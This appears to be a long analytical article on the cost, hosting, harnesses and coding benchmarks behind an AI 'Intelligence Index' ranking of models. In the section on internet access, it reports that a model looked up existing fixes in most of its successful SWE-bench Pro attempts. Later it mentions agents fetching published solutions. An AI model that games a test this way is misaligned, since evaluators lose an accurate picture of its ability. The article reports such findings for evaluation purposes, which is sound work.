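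This matters most for models with steep cache discounts. Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens during the tests, about 100 for every token it generated. Those input tokens would cost about $4,500 at the cached price of $0.16 per million, and about $226,000 at the full price of $8. A customer whose software breaks the cache, for example by putting the current time at the start of every message, could pay far more than they would expect from the chart.

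The price is either the developer's own rate or the median across the companies that host the model. The median is mainly relevant to open-weight models. It is a sensible summary, but nobody has to pay it. If four hosts charged $0.50, $1.00, $1.20 and $3.00, the median would be $1.10, and a buyer could pay less than half that or nearly three times as much. (The hosts may also differ in how well they run the model.)

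### What the last few points cost

The three October leaders show how quickly the cost of a better score rises near the top.

| Change of model | Extra points | Extra cost per task | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 2 | $4.97 | $2.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra to Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | $3.80 | $3.80 |

Over 1,000 tasks, Opus 5.5 would have cost $8,770 more than Sol for a score three points higher. The published scores of Astra and Opus 5.5 differ by one point, and their costs differ by $3.80 per task. The cost of that last point is very uncertain because scores are published as whole numbers, so the real gap could have been anything from almost zero to almost two points. The extra cost per task would be about $1.90 per point if the gap were close to two points, and $38 per point if it were a tenth of a point.

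Fable 5.2 has since set both the highest score on the chart, 65, and the highest cost, $26.54 per task. It scores eight points more than GPT-6.2 Sol and costs about 28 times as much, which works out to an extra $3.20 per task for each additional point. Unlike the one-point lead in October, this lead is much too large to be due to chance.

That still doesn't make it worth $25.60 a task, because an index point doesn't measure anything a customer receives. A law firm might happily pay $25 more for a better analysis of a large contract, but a company would be foolish to pay that much more for each of the million support emails it sorts, and the results probably wouldn't be any different.

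Open-weight models are often, but not always, cheap. On the June version of the index, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99. A month later, Artificial Analysis put Kimi K3 at $0.94 per task, nearly as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and about three times as much as the open-weight GLM-5.2. Moonshot had raised its output price from $4 per million tokens for Kimi K2.6 to $15 for Kimi K3.

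Moonshot's current model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, which is 18 points behind Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* page shows blended prices on Moonshot's own service ranging from $0.70 to about $2.31 per million tokens, so Kimi K3.1 Pro should cost less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's blended price. Its cost per task could be much closer to Astra's if it uses more tokens than Astra does.

### Effort settings and time per task

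Most leading models appear on the chart as several dots, one for each effort setting. Opus 5.5 scores 35 points at $0.98 per task on low effort and 58 points at $10.04 on maximum effort. Each extra point adds an average of about 39 cents to the cost per task, compared with $3.80 per point when moving from Astra to Opus 5.5.

But GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort for $1.27. A buyer with a little over a dollar per task would have got 20 more points from this cheaper model at maximum effort than from Opus 5.5 at low effort. Choosing the best model and then turning down its effort to save money can therefore be a poor strategy. It is better to compare all the dots near the intended budget.

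The price list doesn't show how cost varies with effort, because a token costs the same at every setting. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra a blended price of $7.70 at both maximum and extra-high effort. Moving from maximum to extra-high effort lowers its score from 57 to 55 and its time per task from 19.2 minutes to 9.4. Extra-high effort is probably much cheaper too, since output costs make up a large part of the bill.

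Extra effort is also wasted on tasks a model can already do. In the Kimi K3 experiment, the model attempted five real software problems, each described in eleven ways. It nearly always solved four of them at every effort setting, except when the description of one was just the original bug report. With that description, it succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high or maximum effort. With the ten more structured descriptions of that problem, its average success rate was 99.6%, so writing clearer instructions helped as much as raising the effort setting. The model failed more often on the fifth problem, whichever description it got. Five tasks and one model can't establish a general rule, but the experiment is cheap to repeat on one's own work.

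As well as cost, Artificial Analysis estimates time per task by dividing the number of output tokens by the speed at which a model produces them, either on the developer's own service or at the median host. By this measure, Fable 5.2 takes 44.1 minutes per task, against a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. The estimate excludes the time an agent spends waiting for its programs to run, so real jobs can take longer.

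The time figure also gives a rough estimate of how much of the cost comes from output. Fable 5.2 produces about 103 tokens per second, so 44.1 minutes corresponds to about 270,000 tokens, which cost about $11 at $40 per million. The other $15 or so of its $26.54 must be mostly for input. Shorter output would therefore cut the bill by less than half, unless the model also took fewer turns.

Speed depends on the hosting service as well as the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on both of Moonshot's services, but it takes 37.5 minutes per task on the standard one and 8.0 minutes on the high-speed one. The slower service may be adequate for work that runs overnight, but if a programmer is waiting for the result, the lost half hour can easily cost more than the tokens.

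### Costs that the chart leaves out

Artificial Analysis calculates cost from pay-per-use prices, but many customers pay in other ways. A subscription costs the same however much of the allowance the customer uses, and a large company may have negotiated a discount. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines pays for them even when they are idle. If a server cost $40 an hour and could finish 100 tasks an hour, each task would cost $0.40 when the server was fully used and $4 when it was busy a tenth of the time.

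What a company pays also depends on its mix of work. The published figure averages tasks as different as a factual question and an office project of up to 500 turns. A company that only asks questions would pay a small fraction of that figure, and one that gives agents week-long programming projects could pay many times more. Even the ranking of models by cost might change, because some models use few tokens on easy tasks and many on hard ones.

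Cost per task counts every attempt, successful or not. If a model costs *c* per attempt and succeeds with probability *p*, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get a success, so each success costs *c*/*p* on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) bases an economic framework for comparing models on this idea. Its results suggest that common techniques for getting better answers from an existing model, such as asking several times and taking a vote, are rarely worth the extra cost.

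In most workplaces somebody also has to check the output, and that can cost far more than the model does. If checking one attempt costs *h*:

cost per accepted result = (c + h) / p

GPT-6.1 Terra costs an average of $0.96 per task across the whole index, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs $10.04. This illustration assumes that Terra succeeds 42% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeds 46% of the time. Those rates are the models' FrontierCode scores, which include partial credit, while the costs are not specific to coding tasks.

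| Cost of checking one attempt | Terra, per accepted result | Opus 5.5, per accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.29 | $21.83 |
| $20 | $49.90 | $65.30 |
| $94 | $226 | $226 |
| $150 | $359 | $348 |

If no one checks the output, Opus 5.5 costs almost ten times as much as Terra. The two cost the same when each check costs about $94. Above that, Opus 5.5 is cheaper because it succeeds more often, which leaves fewer attempts to review. At $100 an hour, $94 pays for 56 minutes of an engineer's time, which is longer than many code reviews take but shorter than many legal and financial reviews.

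The break-even point depends heavily on the success rates. It would fall to about $63 if Opus 5.5 succeeded 48% of the time and rise to about $190 at 44%. FrontierCode has only 132 tasks, so a four-point difference between two models could be luck. In that case, no amount of checking would justify the more expensive model.

The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a model that has misread a task tends to misread it again. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), an analysis for investors, makes this objection and points out that dividing by the success rate makes cheap models look better than they are. In the extreme case, retrying never helps and a person has to do every task the model fails. Using Opus 5.5 instead of Terra then costs $9.08 more per task and saves a person 4 tasks in every 100, which works out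 to $227 for each task saved. Both models' work gets one check, so the cost of checking doesn't affect the comparison, and Opus 5.5 is the better value only if doing a task by hand costs more than $227.

Neither version includes the cost of mistakes that the reviewer misses. That cost may be trivial when a model writes marketing copy, but it could be the largest cost when a model changes payroll records.

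### Measuring how fast prices fall

When OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol, it kept the price at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The new model scored two points higher, so customers were getting more for their money, but the list price alone didn't show this.

Economists have long had this problem with computers, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies their methods to AI. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, many from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's pages. He linked the prices to a capability scale, which he estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores using a method from the same family as the Progress Index's. He compared two ways of measuring the change in price per token between January 2025 and July 2026.

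The first way follows each model's own price from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software. The second, called a hedonic index, estimates how price depends on quality:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

The coefficient β is the price of extra capability. The month effects then show how much prices changed for a model of constant capability.

The first method gave a fall of 7% a year and the second a fall of about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logarithms, but the models on sale also became more capable. At the estimated price of capability, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year. Subtracting it from the price rise leaves −0.51, which is a fall of about 40%. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered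 his data. He found no further decline from January to July 2026.

Zhu checked the capability scale, which used ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones, and found that six of the benchmarks behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination could explain this, but so could other differences between the years. When he removed the six and estimated everything again, the ranking of the 496 models in the comparison hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. The measured fall in prices changed much more. The table converts his results into percentages for three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's capability.

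| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Draw several plausible values for each model | 40% a year | 29% a year |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the typical value | 53% a year | 30% a year |
| Treat the estimates as exact | 59% a year | 32% a year |

The difference is small enough to be due to chance under the first treatment, which Zhu had chosen in advance, but not under the other two.

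A change like this can occur without altering the ranking, because a price index also depends on the distances between models. Suppose three models cost $1, $2 and $3 and score 10, 20 and 30. Going from the second to the third costs 10 cents per point. If better tests raised the third model's score to 60, the order would be the same, but each of those points would cost 2.5 cents. The cost of the last few points on the Intelligence Index has the same weakness. The $3.80 difference in cost between Astra and Opus 5.5 is real, but the cost per point can change with the next revision.

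Zhu's price per completed task shows how hard that is to measure. In the November revision of *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu withdrew the August abstract's claim that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use was growing faster than token prices were falling. He had taken token counts from a single set of measurements, which Artificial Analysis made in July or August 2026, and applied them to every earlier month. Of his three per-task series, two now rise and one falls, but none of the changes is distinguishable from zero.

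Other evidence suggests that the cost of reaching a given level of performance is still falling. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that it has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but his data include too few of the cheapest models to test this estimate. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 about ten weeks after Astra's launch, at 15% of the cost.

Artificial Analysis now tracks the same thing by charting the cost per task of reaching fixed levels on the Progress Index. The problem in Zhu's audit affects this chart less, because the chart depends on which models reach a level, not on how far they exceed it. But it follows only the cheapest model that reaches each level, so a customer who keeps the same model for a year won't see the same drop in their bill.

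## How the hosting company and the test software change a model's score

The same model can also get different scores depending on which company's servers run it, which harness gives it tools, and how the sandbox limits its time, memory and internet access. The sandbox is the isolated machine that carries out the model's commands.

The host matters most for open-weight models, because many companies can offer the same model. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 28 endpoints, or hosted versions of the model, from 24 companies. Some companies sell both a standard and a faster version. All the endpoints start from the same weights, but their answers aren't always equally good.

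### Why the same weights can give different results

One reason is numerical precision. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters in an 8-bit format, which take up about 753 gigabytes. Rounding them to 4 bits halves that, so a host needs fewer chips and can usually answer faster. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 256 for 8 bits, so the rounding changes the model slightly. Six of the 28 GLM-5.3 endpoints are labeled 4-bit. Some developers design their models for 4-bit storage, so the label isn't always a bad sign. When Artificial Analysis set up its own copy of Kimi K3 at the recommended precision, it ran most of the model in a 4-bit format.

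Limits on output length can lower a score even more. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and if the host cuts it off first, there is no answer to mark. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 output tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, and that several hosts allowed fewer. Some hosts also cut answers off below the limit they advertised.

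Tool calls can fail too. To run a command, a model writes a request in a particular format, and the host's software has to recognise it and pass it on. If the software misreads the request, the tool never runs. If a host spoiled 1% of tool calls and a job needed 100 of them, only about 37% of jobs would finish without a fault. Agents can often notice an error and try again, so the damage is usually smaller, but these errors can still make a host that seems fine for chat poor for agentic work.

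Finally, hosts may use the wrong settings or ignore the customer's. When Epoch AI used gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock through the reseller OpenRouter, it found that the effort setting didn't reach the model. The model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, averaging four runs for each host, and found that every model's score varied by host. The differences were larger for the newer GLM-4.6 than for the established Qwen3, probably because hosts had not yet fixed their early bugs. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, so some of the differences came from overloaded servers. This makes sense for comparing services, but it exaggerates the differences in the quality of the answers customers receive.

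### Measuring the hosts

Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate score for hosts, the Endpoint Accuracy Index. It runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference, then gives the same three tests to each endpoint. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes them:

| Test | What it measures | Questions or tasks | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500 | Tool calls | 500 | 3 |
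| HLE-250 | Hard reasoning | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reasoning over about 100,000 tokens of documents | 25 | 25 |

The company divides the endpoint's result on each test by the reference result and averages the three ratios:

endpoint accuracy = 100 × (T / T₀ + R / R₀ + L / L₀) / 3

*T*, *R* and *L* are the endpoint's scores for tool calls, reasoning and long documents, and the zeros mark the reference scores. An endpoint that matches the reference gets 100%.

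Artificial Analysis (2026) published the first results in August, and they showed large differences for some models. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on tool calls, while the reference scored 37%. The GLM-5.2 endpoints with the tightest output limits scored at most half as high as the reference on hard reasoning. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference within the margin of error.

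Kimi K3's hosts also had fairly similar scores. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* gives version 1.0 results for ten of its 17 endpoints. Databricks scored lowest at 93%, Parasail scored highest at 102%, and the other eight scored between 97% and 100%. Parasail's 102% is probably luck, since a host has no obvious way to improve on the official weights. Databricks' shortfall may be partly due to its smaller context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), which was 205,000 tokens, compared with about a million elsewhere. The cheapest host, Makora, scored 97%, so price was a poor guide to performance.

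A 7% shortfall would lower Kimi K3's score on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index from 44 to about 41. That three-point drop is often larger than the gap between neighbouring models, though the comparison is rough because the two indexes use different tests.

An average of three tests can also hide a serious fault. A gpt-oss-120b endpoint that scored 22% on tool calls and matched the reference on the other two tests would still get 86% overall. On Artificial Analysis' page for *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a chart of hosts includes only endpoints with at least 90% accuracy, but an endpoint could get nearly 30% fewer tool calls right than the reference and still be included. The tool-calling result is worth checking separately for anyone building an agent.

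Artificial Analysis gives each result a 95% confidence interval and calls an endpoint "within range" if the interval includes 100%. An endpoint within range may still be worse than the reference. For example, a result of 95% with a margin of 6 points is within range, while a more precise result of 97% with a margin of 2 points is significantly below 100%. Version 1.1 raised the repeats on the long-document test, which still has only 25 questions, from 10 to 25. This should make that test's interval about 40% narrower if the scores vary as much as before.

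The reference isn't perfect either. To run Meta's Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis had to fix the software that reads tool calls. It publishes its settings, so others can look for mistakes. On every endpoint, it uses the developer's recommended temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. That makes the comparison fair, but a customer who keeps a host's defaults may get worse results than those in the index.

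### Moonshot's checks

Moonshot AI was checking the hosts of its Kimi models before this index existed. After it released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores, and the company traced many of them to wrong settings. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and checks that software passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Moonshot then found widespread differences between hosts that settings alone didn't explain.

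Moonshot responded by releasing the Kimi Vendor Verifier with Kimi K2.6. The tool first checks that the host enforces the right settings, then tests text recognition in images, other visual questions, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. Leading models have mastered the mathematics problems, but these require very long answers, which can expose small rounding errors and memory bugs that a short answer would hide. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, and Moonshot has published all of it except the programming test.

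Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it benefits if customers think only its own service runs Kimi properly. But an engineer working with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, had the same problem. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls in the test without a formatting error, while the engineer's first attempt with vLLM gave very different results. In Artificial Analysis' later figures, however, Together AI and Nebius both matched the reference on Kimi K3, as did Moonshot's own service.

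### How harnesses and sandboxes move coding scores

According to Epoch AI, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Luck could explain some of these differences, but they are too large to be luck alone. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on the same benchmark and found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run.

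The sandbox has a smaller effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model, one harness and six levels of memory and processing power. At the strictest level, the system stopped a task as soon as it went over the recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed for technical reasons. With no limit, 0.5% did, and the model's score was 6 percentage points higher.

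Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score hardly changed because the model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Beyond that, they let the model use methods that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models installed a large set of standard Python packages, which used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. A strict limit favours the second approach, so the sandbox can affect the models' ranking as well as their scores.

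On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times as much memory raised the model's score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless they know the test conditions matched. It saw the same pattern in several Claude models but didn't test other companies' models rigorously.

A 6-point change on Terminal-Bench would change a model's Intelligence Index total by 0.6 points. If its scores on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science also changed by 6 points, the total would change by 2.4 points. These figures apply when one model runs in a sandbox with generous limits and another runs in a strict one. The index tests every model under the same limits, so the effect on its ranking should be smaller.

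Internet access can affect a model's score more than memory does. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined attempts on SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid each project's later history, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's lead grew from about 12 points to 19.

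### The harnesses in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses the same harness for every model within a test, but not the same one for every test.

| Test | Harness | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Stirrup | 500 turns; 20 minutes per command |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Stirrup | 500 turns; a time limit on each attempt |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | mini-swe-agent | 500 steps; time limits set by the task authors |
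| Terminal-Bench-Science | mini-swe-agent | 1,000 steps; 30 seconds per command |
| AutomationBench-AA | The benchmark's own environment | 50 turns |

Mini-swe-agent is a deliberately simple public harness that gives a model little more than a command line. Because of its 30-second limit, a model has to run a long calculation in the background and come back for the result. This is reasonable to expect of an agent, but a model used to waiting for commands to finish could lose time before it adapts.

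The harness also keeps the full task history in the model's context and never summarises it. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the smallest context window among the GLM-5.3 endpoints, 164,000 tokens, would fill after 164 steps. A customer of that host might be unable to finish tasks that the same model completed in the index's tests.

In September, Artificial Analysis moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and replaced Terminus 2, the harness for its terminal tests, with mini-swe-agent. Scores fell that month, perhaps partly because of the new harness, but readers can't tell from the published totals how much of the drop came from the harness and how much from the harder tasks.

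### One standard harness or each model's own tools

The clearest recent example of the test software, or harness, changing a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% score.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can carry forward from one move to the next. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, at low effort, scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% on the adapted one. The adapted runs also cost less at every effort setting.

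OpenAI argues that a test should run a model with the settings OpenAI's customers use. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped older moves once the record grew long enough. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A company that uses OpenAI's coding product will have both features switched on, so the lower score is a poor guide to the performance it would get.

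But if every developer chooses its own harness, the comparison is between products rather than models. Developers can also keep adjusting a harness until it does well on a particular test. ARC Prize wants to know how models perform under the same minimal conditions, and argues that a truly general AI should be able to cope with them.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is the worst option because readers may not notice that the harnesses differ. In one set of results, Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 lists each rival's best score across harnesses, using Claude Code for GLM-5.2, Terminus 2 for two Claude models and Codex for OpenAI's. This favors the rivals, but the best of several scores is partly due to luck, and a model that more people have tested has had more chances at a lucky score.

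Artificial Analysis is right to use a standard harness for a ranking. It follows the same principle on GDP.pdf, where it extracts the text of each document itself instead of using the developers' upload features. But every harness favours some models. One that never summarises a long record favours models with large context windows, and ARC Prize's favours models that take good notes. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with clear labels, and Artificial Analysis could do the same for at least one of its terminal tests.

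### What to check before choosing an open-weight model

Buyers first need to check that the weights are available, because the index can list a model before anyone outside its developer can download it, as it did with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. SemiAnalysis noted after GLM-5.3's August score that Z.AI was still promising the weights "in two weeks", and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to concerns about cybersecurity risk. Until the weights are out, a buyer depends on the developer as with a proprietary model, and the developer could still decide not to release them.

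The licence determines how a firm may use a model it has downloaded. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.AI released GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which permits commercial use only with restrictions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3*. Artificial Analysis describes the Kimi K3 licence the same way. A firm that approved an earlier model therefore needs to check the next one's terms for its own case, particularly if it plans to sell a service built on the model.

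A buyer then has to choose a specific endpoint, because one host may offer the same model at two speeds or precisions. The endpoint's context window and output limit should be large enough for the longest job the buyer expects. Its accuracy result should be recent, since hosts change their software and Artificial Analysis doesn't monitor accuracy continuously. Results for older models can quickly become outdated. Artificial Analysis has already marked Kimi K3 as deprecated and stopped updating most of the model's speed measurements.

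Short output is a warning sign that is easy to check. In the August results, the lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b wrote only about half as many tokens as the reference. A buyer can send the same fifty or so tasks to the developer's own service and to a cheaper host, with the same settings, and compare the length of the output, the number of failed tool calls and the results. If the cheaper host's answers are much shorter, it may be cutting the model's reasoning short, in which case the buyer is paying less partly because the model is doing less work.

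A company that runs the model itself avoids surprise changes by a host but takes on the same technical problems. The commands Artificial Analysis publishes for each of its reference copies are a good starting point. Its copy of Kimi K3 needed eight Nvidia B300 chips. That hardware is a serious investment, and the company also has to check that tool calls work.

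## What the coding tests measure and what they miss

A model that is good at one kind of programming can be mediocre at another. The coding quarter of the Intelligence Index combines two tests. In FrontierCode 2.0, a model changes existing open-source software and has to meet its maintainers' standards. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, it does technical jobs on a command line and is graded only on the result. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode with 46%. Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench with 67% but scored only 25.5% on FrontierCode.

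### A FrontierCode task and its grade

Open-source maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into their projects' code. More than 20 maintainers wrote FrontierCode tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They specified in advance what a change must do for them to merge it.

The 132 tasks in version 2.0 are private, but *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes one from version 1.0, which used largely the same method. The task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The model must write a function, LOG_WARNING, that puts "warning:" in front of a message and always sends it to standard error, the channel where programs report problems. It must then use this function for every warning in the project.

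Claude Opus 4.8 mishandled warnings that run over several lines. It used LOG_WARNING for the first line and sent the others straight to standard error. Users would see the same text either way, but if a maintainer later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. This solution gets zero because one of the task's blocking checks requires the whole message to go through LOG_WARNING.

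Blocking checks cover the faults that would make a maintainer refuse a change. An attempt that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%, depending on lesser matters such as style, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Opus 5.5's score of 46% therefore means it passed every blocking check in 46% to 66% of its attempts. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the range is about 26% to 36%.

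FrontierCode uses ordinary tests to check whether a change works and whether it breaks anything else. It also runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the repair can't detect the fault. Less usually, it also limits which files a model may change and how many lines, and uses an LLM to grade the code's style and design.

Another tool adapts the reference tests to the model's solution, for instance when the model uses a different function name. This addresses a known weakness of older coding benchmarks. OpenAI explains that the tests in a real project often check one particular change, so they can reject a different solution that is just as good.

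A zero for the LOG_WARNING solution still seems harsh. A reviewer could point out the problem in one sentence, and the model could probably fix it in a minute. FrontierCode gives this solution the same score as one that doesn't run. This scoring suits a company that wants agents to work unsupervised, but it understates how useful a model is to a team that reviews every change.

### A Terminal-Bench task and its grade

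Terminal-Bench tasks are public, and *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Cognition's launch announcement for its own FrontierCode, quotes one to show how detailed the instructions are. The model has to build a much faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. That part checks whether two graphs have the same structure when the names of the points don't matter.

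The replacement must pass two checks. The first compares its answers with those of NetworkX on many kinds of graph, including empty graphs and graphs in which a point connects to itself. The instructions include a warning that Python treats the number 1 and the value True as equal, so a replacement that stored them as two separate points could fail this check.

The second gate times both libraries on pairs of random graphs with 300 points, each joined to five others. The geometric mean of the speed-ups must be at least 5,000 times. If there were only two pairs, speed-ups of 10,000 and 2,500 times would just meet the threshold.

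A checking program applies both gates on a separate machine image that the agent can't reach, and an attempt passes only if every test does. A replacement that gave perfect answers and ran 4,900 times faster would get zero. The score doesn't depend on how readable the code is or whether anyone but its author could maintain it. Each pass among a model's 198 attempts adds about half a percentage point to its score on the test, or 0.05 points on the Intelligence Index.

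Much of the benchmark falls outside ordinary software development. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists its fields as software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media, and the task names include nextjs-performance, medical-claims-processing, freecad-impeller and music-harmony. The 66 tasks average about nine per field, too few to show which model is best at, say, database work.

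A difficult task can also be faulty. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but left the order of the 19 agents almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. When a test has faults like these, its ranking of agents is more trustworthy than their scores.

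Terminal-Bench's maintainers have kept repairing the benchmark since then. For version 4.0, they fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two had public solutions, models refused to do two, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The maintainers also gave every task an eight-hour limit, so frontier models rarely run out of time. AI developers have a stake in the benchmark too, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.AI and SpaceX's AI division help fund the leaderboard runs.

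Public tasks also carry a risk of contamination. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes one precaution, a distinctive string of text in the published data that helps developers keep the data out of their training sets, but only if they look for the string. For its separate index of coding agents, Artificial Analysis has an AI agent read every passing attempt, and scores the attempt zero if the model fetched a published solution.

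### Two tests, two different leaders

The disagreement predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compared seven models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 1.1, the previous version of FrontierCode.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 55.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 27.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0% | 20.3% |
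| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0% | 7.6% |

The two tests rank the models in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.82, but the gaps between scores differ. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, was less than a point behind Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode and 28.5 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench, about three times what Cognition had reported for Kimi K3, but its score on FrontierCode 2.0 rose only from 17.7% to 25.5%. These comparisons are rough because Cognition published the K3 figures and Artificial Analysis ran the later tests, possibly with a different harness. Still, a different harness is unlikely to explain the 45-point gain on Terminal-Bench.

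One likely reason is that a program can mark each attempt at a Terminal-Bench task right or wrong, so a developer can train a model on thousands of similar tasks. A maintainer's idea of good design is harder to turn into an automatic reward. Moonshot may have concentrated on terminal work or trained on tasks close to the public ones, but the scores can't show which.

Kimi's lead on Terminal-Bench is also less certain than its deficit on FrontierCode. In late November, Kimi scored 67.2% on Terminal-Bench, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 64.1%. The difference between first and third is six successful attempts out of 198, so Kimi is one of several models at the top. On FrontierCode, it trails Opus 5.5 by 20 points, which is much too large a gap to put down to luck.

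The coding category's 60:40 weighting hides this difference:

Kimi K3.1 Pro's coding score = 0.6 × 25.5 + 0.4 × 67.2 = 42.2

A model that scored 42% on both tests would have almost the same coding score as Kimi. It would be the better choice for a team that maintains a payments library, because it would score 16 or 17 points higher on FrontierCode. Kimi would be better for a team that writes one-off data conversions or speeds up machine-learning jobs, since it would lead by 25 points on Terminal-Bench. Neither team could see this from a single coding score of 42. In the Intelligence Index, Kimi gets 6.7 points from Terminal-Bench and 3.8 from FrontierCode, although FrontierCode has the larger weight.

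The simplest remedy is to read the two results separately. A team choosing a coding product, not just a model, can also use the Coding Agent Index, which gives equal weight to FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and a set of 124 questions about how existing code works. The other two tests barely cover this skill, which is useful because a programmer who has inherited an unfamiliar system may need explanations before changing anything.

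### What FrontierCode improved

The current pair is a large improvement on the coding tests that Artificial Analysis has dropped. One of these, LiveCodeBench, collects new problems from programming competition sites, according to Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark Leaderboard*. Using new problems was a sensible defence against memorised answers, but competition problems are self-contained and nobody has to maintain the solutions.

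SciCode's subject matter was closer to real work. It has 288 small problems taken from 80 larger ones that scientists chose. According to Epoch AI, the score is the share of the small problems for which a model's Python code passes the test cases. This helps show whether a model can turn a formula into code. On either test, a clumsy solution that gave the right output scored as well as an elegant one.

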